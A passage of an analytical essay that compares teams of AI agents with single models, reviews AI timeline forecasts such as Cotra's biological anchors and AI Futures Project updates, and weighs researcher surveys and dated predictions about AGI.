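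The comparison between kinds of pairs is more useful, because both had the same advantage. Pairs from one model family had a fitted floor of 2.23, about the same as a single model, while pairs from different families had a floor of 2.04. The 2.23 figure can't be exactly right, since adding a second model never makes an ideal selector worse. The lower floor for pairs from different families agrees with the smaller correlations that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured between families, but it doesn't show that a real system would choose the right model.

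### Why the results differ

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends partly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published in December 2025 by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, compared the two on tasks that involve tools. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent, as its members could examine revenue, costs and market conditions separately. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39–70% worse. Each step in those tasks changes what is possible next, so dividing the work mostly adds messages and misunderstandings. Teams also gained less where a single agent already did well.

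Tran and Kiela's questions are closer to the planning tasks, since each fact leads to the next, and a single model did well on them. An exam question doesn't divide into parts as financial analysis does, but voting and Mixture-of-Agents suit it because several attempts can catch different mistakes.

The comparison also depends on the size of the computation budget. Splitting a small budget leaves each agent too little computation to reason with, but as the budget grows, a single chain stops improving and the teams catch up. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend plain repeated sampling for budgets up to about three times the computation of one chain, and Mixture-of-Agents above that. They also found that extra computation of any kind added about two points on easy questions and about nine on hard ones.

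Once the budget is large enough, the gain from combining models depends on how diverse they are. Copies of the same model share most of their errors, so adding more than a few brings little further benefit. Combining different models can bring a larger gain, but it usually means including weaker ones, and the same budget could often be spent on one larger model instead. The results with Llama suggest that the larger model would perform better when the smaller ones contribute no additional knowledge.

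All of this evidence comes from models well behind those of late 2026. Tran and Kiela found that, with no cap on thinking, newer versions of Gemini improved both the single model and the team, with the single model usually slightly ahead. But their questions fit easily into one context, unlike a project that runs for days. On such a project, even a strong model may lose track of what it has read, and their theory allows a team to win when that happens.

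### Combining answers is not competing for a workspace

The agents' answers in these studies never have to compete for a small shared channel, so none of the methods is a workspace. A workspace could do better than these methods if it brought the right fact to the right module early, or worse if it shut out a correct minority answer.

CTM-AI comes closest to a direct test, but Yu and colleagues didn't give every method the same budget, and most of CTM-AI's processors were copies.

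A better test would run several different models of similar ability twice, with the same total computation each time. In the first run, every message would go to every model. In the second, the messages would compete and only the winner would go out. The difference in performance between the two runs would measure the value of competition. A third run, in which the best single model used the same total computation alone, would show whether the group performs better than one model.

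## What the two views predict and how forecasts have fared

If size is the main constraint on human-like AI, forecasters can estimate a date from how much computation such a system needs and how fast spending, chips and data are growing. If the constraint is a design that nobody has found yet, the date depends on when somebody finds it. Assuming the chance of finding it is the same every year, a 20% annual chance gives even odds of a discovery within about three years, a 5% chance within about 14 years, and a 1% chance within about 69. AI has had too few comparable discoveries to show which figure is closest.

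### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on computation is Ajeya Cotra's draft report on transformative AI, posted in September 2020. *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this as AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra used biology to guess how much more a transformative system would need. The main guesses combined the brain's computing capacity with the length of the tasks the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another guess counted all the computation done by animals' brains during evolution.

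According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave these anchors 90% of the weight and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. That 10% is the closest the forecast comes to the view that scale isn't enough. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the resulting forecast was a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

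That median now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training only about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, a tripling. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well. The low efficiency estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress than this on a transformative system and admitted doing very little research on this part of the model.

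Effective computation is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the increase needed at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032. More careful versions of the calculation moved by a similar amount. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave 2043, and the same model with measured growth rates gives 2030.

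Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, objected at the time that a new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete. Alexander replies that none has appeared, since even the reasoning models of 2024 only altered the existing trend. But Yudkowsky also argued, correctly, that a second route can only bring the date forward. If scaling has a 50% chance of succeeding by some year and an undiscovered design has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Someone who doubts scaling therefore needn't expect a long wait.

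Measuring progress in effective computation also obscures much of the disagreement. A new method that reaches the same result with a third of the computation counts as tripling the supply. This works for more efficient ways of doing what models already do. But if a workspace would provide an ability that no amount of computation could give a present-day model, no multiplier could represent the gain. Cotra listed such breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress, but only steady progress has a trend to extrapolate.

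### A forecast that includes AI's own research

Newer forecasting models account for AI speeding up the research that improves it. One, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats computation and software progress separately. It first predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective computation this requires from three kinds of evidence: the length of coding tasks that models can finish, AI companies' revenue, and uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI.

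They also give a simpler version based on uplift alone. If *u* is uplift, then *u* − 1 is the gain from AI, and the simple version assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months:

months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

This gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. If the present uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a study of programmers, the date becomes May 2029.

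The full model's forecasts differ more. The median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland also left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070, about 40 years after his median date, which allows for the possibility that the present approach won't be enough.

These dates have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They now expect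 AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the improvement, but that is a large claim to rest on one heavily redacted report. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics think Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computation explains the improvement. In September, before METR's report, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that his own forecast might do the same.

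Software progress remains the hardest part to estimate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies the two main uncertainties as how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective computation translates into automated work. It projects that software efficiency will rise by between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. That range is wide enough to allow for new designs, but it doesn't indicate whether they would have competing modules.

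### What AI researchers believe

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of AI researchers in March 2025. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Fortune (2025) treated the result as support for Yann LeCun's view that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI.

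The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore describe a smaller and more interested group than the full 475.

The question covers all current approaches, not just language models, but doesn't define scaling one up. Someone could reasonably answer "unlikely" because they expected one new training method to be enough, or because they thought a model would need to keep learning after its release, with no change to how its parts communicate.

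The survey also didn't ask what should replace scaling. The nearest evidence is from its questions on reasoning, where 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Hand-written rules are close to the opposite of what the bitter lesson recommends, but they also differ from a workspace of competing modules. Among those who answered on embodiment, 75% thought it important for the future of AI research. The sceptics Transformer describes are just as divided, with some building world models and others relying on reinforcement learning or on mixtures of neural networks and symbolic rules. The majority who doubt scaling alone may therefore include very few supporters of competing modules.

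The answers are also nearly two years old. They came before GPT-5, the AI-written proofs of 2026 and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, any of which might have changed some minds.

### Dated claims and their outcomes

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in 2022. R&D World notes that he also predicted GPT-5 would disappoint. On the other side, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast to the US government of systems "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* the same spring. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports a prediction about software that Dario Amodei made at Davos.

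| Date | Claim | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about a stall; some of the weaknesses remain |
| Before August 2025 | Marcus: GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Right about its reception, but progress then sped up |
| February 2025 | LeCun: no human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" | Untested, because developers changed their methods too |
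| By March 2025 | Amodei: AGI "could come as early as 2026" | Not by most definitions |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open; met in mathematics, not across most disciplines |
| Spring 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI could surpass people at many kinds of task by 2027 | Still open; running somewhat late in August |
| January 2026 | Amodei: AI will do most software engineering end to end in 6–12 months | Due by January; AI writes most of the code, but companies still need engineers |
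| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman: AGI "within the next couple years" | Still open |
| September 2026 | Brockman: people may date AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra | Disputed; ARC Prize declined to call it AGI |

Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has fared worst. In four years, models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in mathematics, and larger training runs were an important reason. His argument that larger models also needed other methods is defensible. He made a similar argument in 2026 in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, citing a mediocre new model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right first time around". Those failures show that a company can spend enormous sums and still fall behind, but the two companies' rivals were also spending enormous sums, and their models kept getting better.

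The optimists set dates, which makes their errors easier to find. LeCun's claim has no date, and no amount of progress short of AGI could disprove it. Some optimistic claims are nearly as hard to disprove. Sam Altman's remark in early 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view could hardly turn out false, and "as early as 2026" allows for any later year. How a forecaster defines AGI can also make a claim harder to disprove. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but by AGI he meant an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

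*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these forecasts and the easiest to check. In February 2026 its creators judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected. By August their estimate was 70–90%. In November they found that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, though this is only one of the quantities it forecasts. So far progress has been a little slower than the scenario predicted, a much smaller error than Cotra's or Marcus's.

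None of these outcomes tests the competing-modules view. Its supporters made no comparable prediction, such as a date by which a unified model would stop improving or a task it would never manage.

### General intelligence from a group of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) come closest to such a prediction in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent, and they call this patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results, so the group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

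One capable model with the same tools could now do all four jobs in this example, but their economic argument is stronger. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if leading models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support a great many specialists, and progress would come largely from better matching of tasks to specialists. Common standards for communication between agents make this easier. If connecting agents remains expensive, they will have few connections and general intelligence will arrive later.

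Patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, across enough fields to count as general. The change could happen gradually, or suddenly if a better program for assigning tasks appears. They allow the network to include people, provided that the agents set the goals and the people do only narrow jobs.

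*From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence. It attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of any one person, and to diversity, which lets specialists achieve what a uniform group can't.

A patchwork of this kind has specialised modules but usually no workspace, meaning a small channel whose content every agent receives. Agents can bid for work in a market where everyone may see the prices, but thousands of deals can go through at once. If patchwork AGI arrived, it would be stronger evidence for specialisation than for competition for attention.

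The forecast also depends on single models remaining weak at some tasks. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks longer than three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one model fills its gaps before the network becomes dense enough, the unified system will reach human-like intelligence first, and the network will only be a cheaper way to use that model.

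### Whether a million agents would be smarter

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam accepts the achievement but points out that the number of agents doesn't measure how much the later ones contributed.

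Naam separates speed from intelligence. A million agents can work through a million independent problems about a million times as fast as one, but on a single hard problem, extra agents help less and less. If performance grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling performance takes four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Naam argues that the best evidence from larger teams shows even weaker scaling than this, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same small gain at best, and often a shrinking one.

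Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns to research labour. In a model by Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Ten doublings, or 1,024 times the labour, would make it improve about 14,000 times as fast. With Naam's power of 0.1, the same increase would only double performance.

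The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two sides measure different things. A team's score on hard questions has a ceiling and is a poor guide to how many useful experiments the team could run in a month. Much of AI research consists of trying many variations, which agents can do in parallel. Naam acknowledges this and doubts only that more agents would produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement may need.

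The reply is strongest against copies of one model, and the equal-budget experiments with copies mostly support it. It applies less to the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, which gets its abilities from members with different skills and tools. But they also see an advantage in agents that may be copies of a single model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. A network can't get the full benefit of both, and Naam's argument applies more strongly the more alike its members are.

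Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's article, doubts that the argument matters much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly. His doubt is fair when forecasting a date, because a group of agents could be the first system to count as generally intelligent, but probably only shortly before one of its members did.
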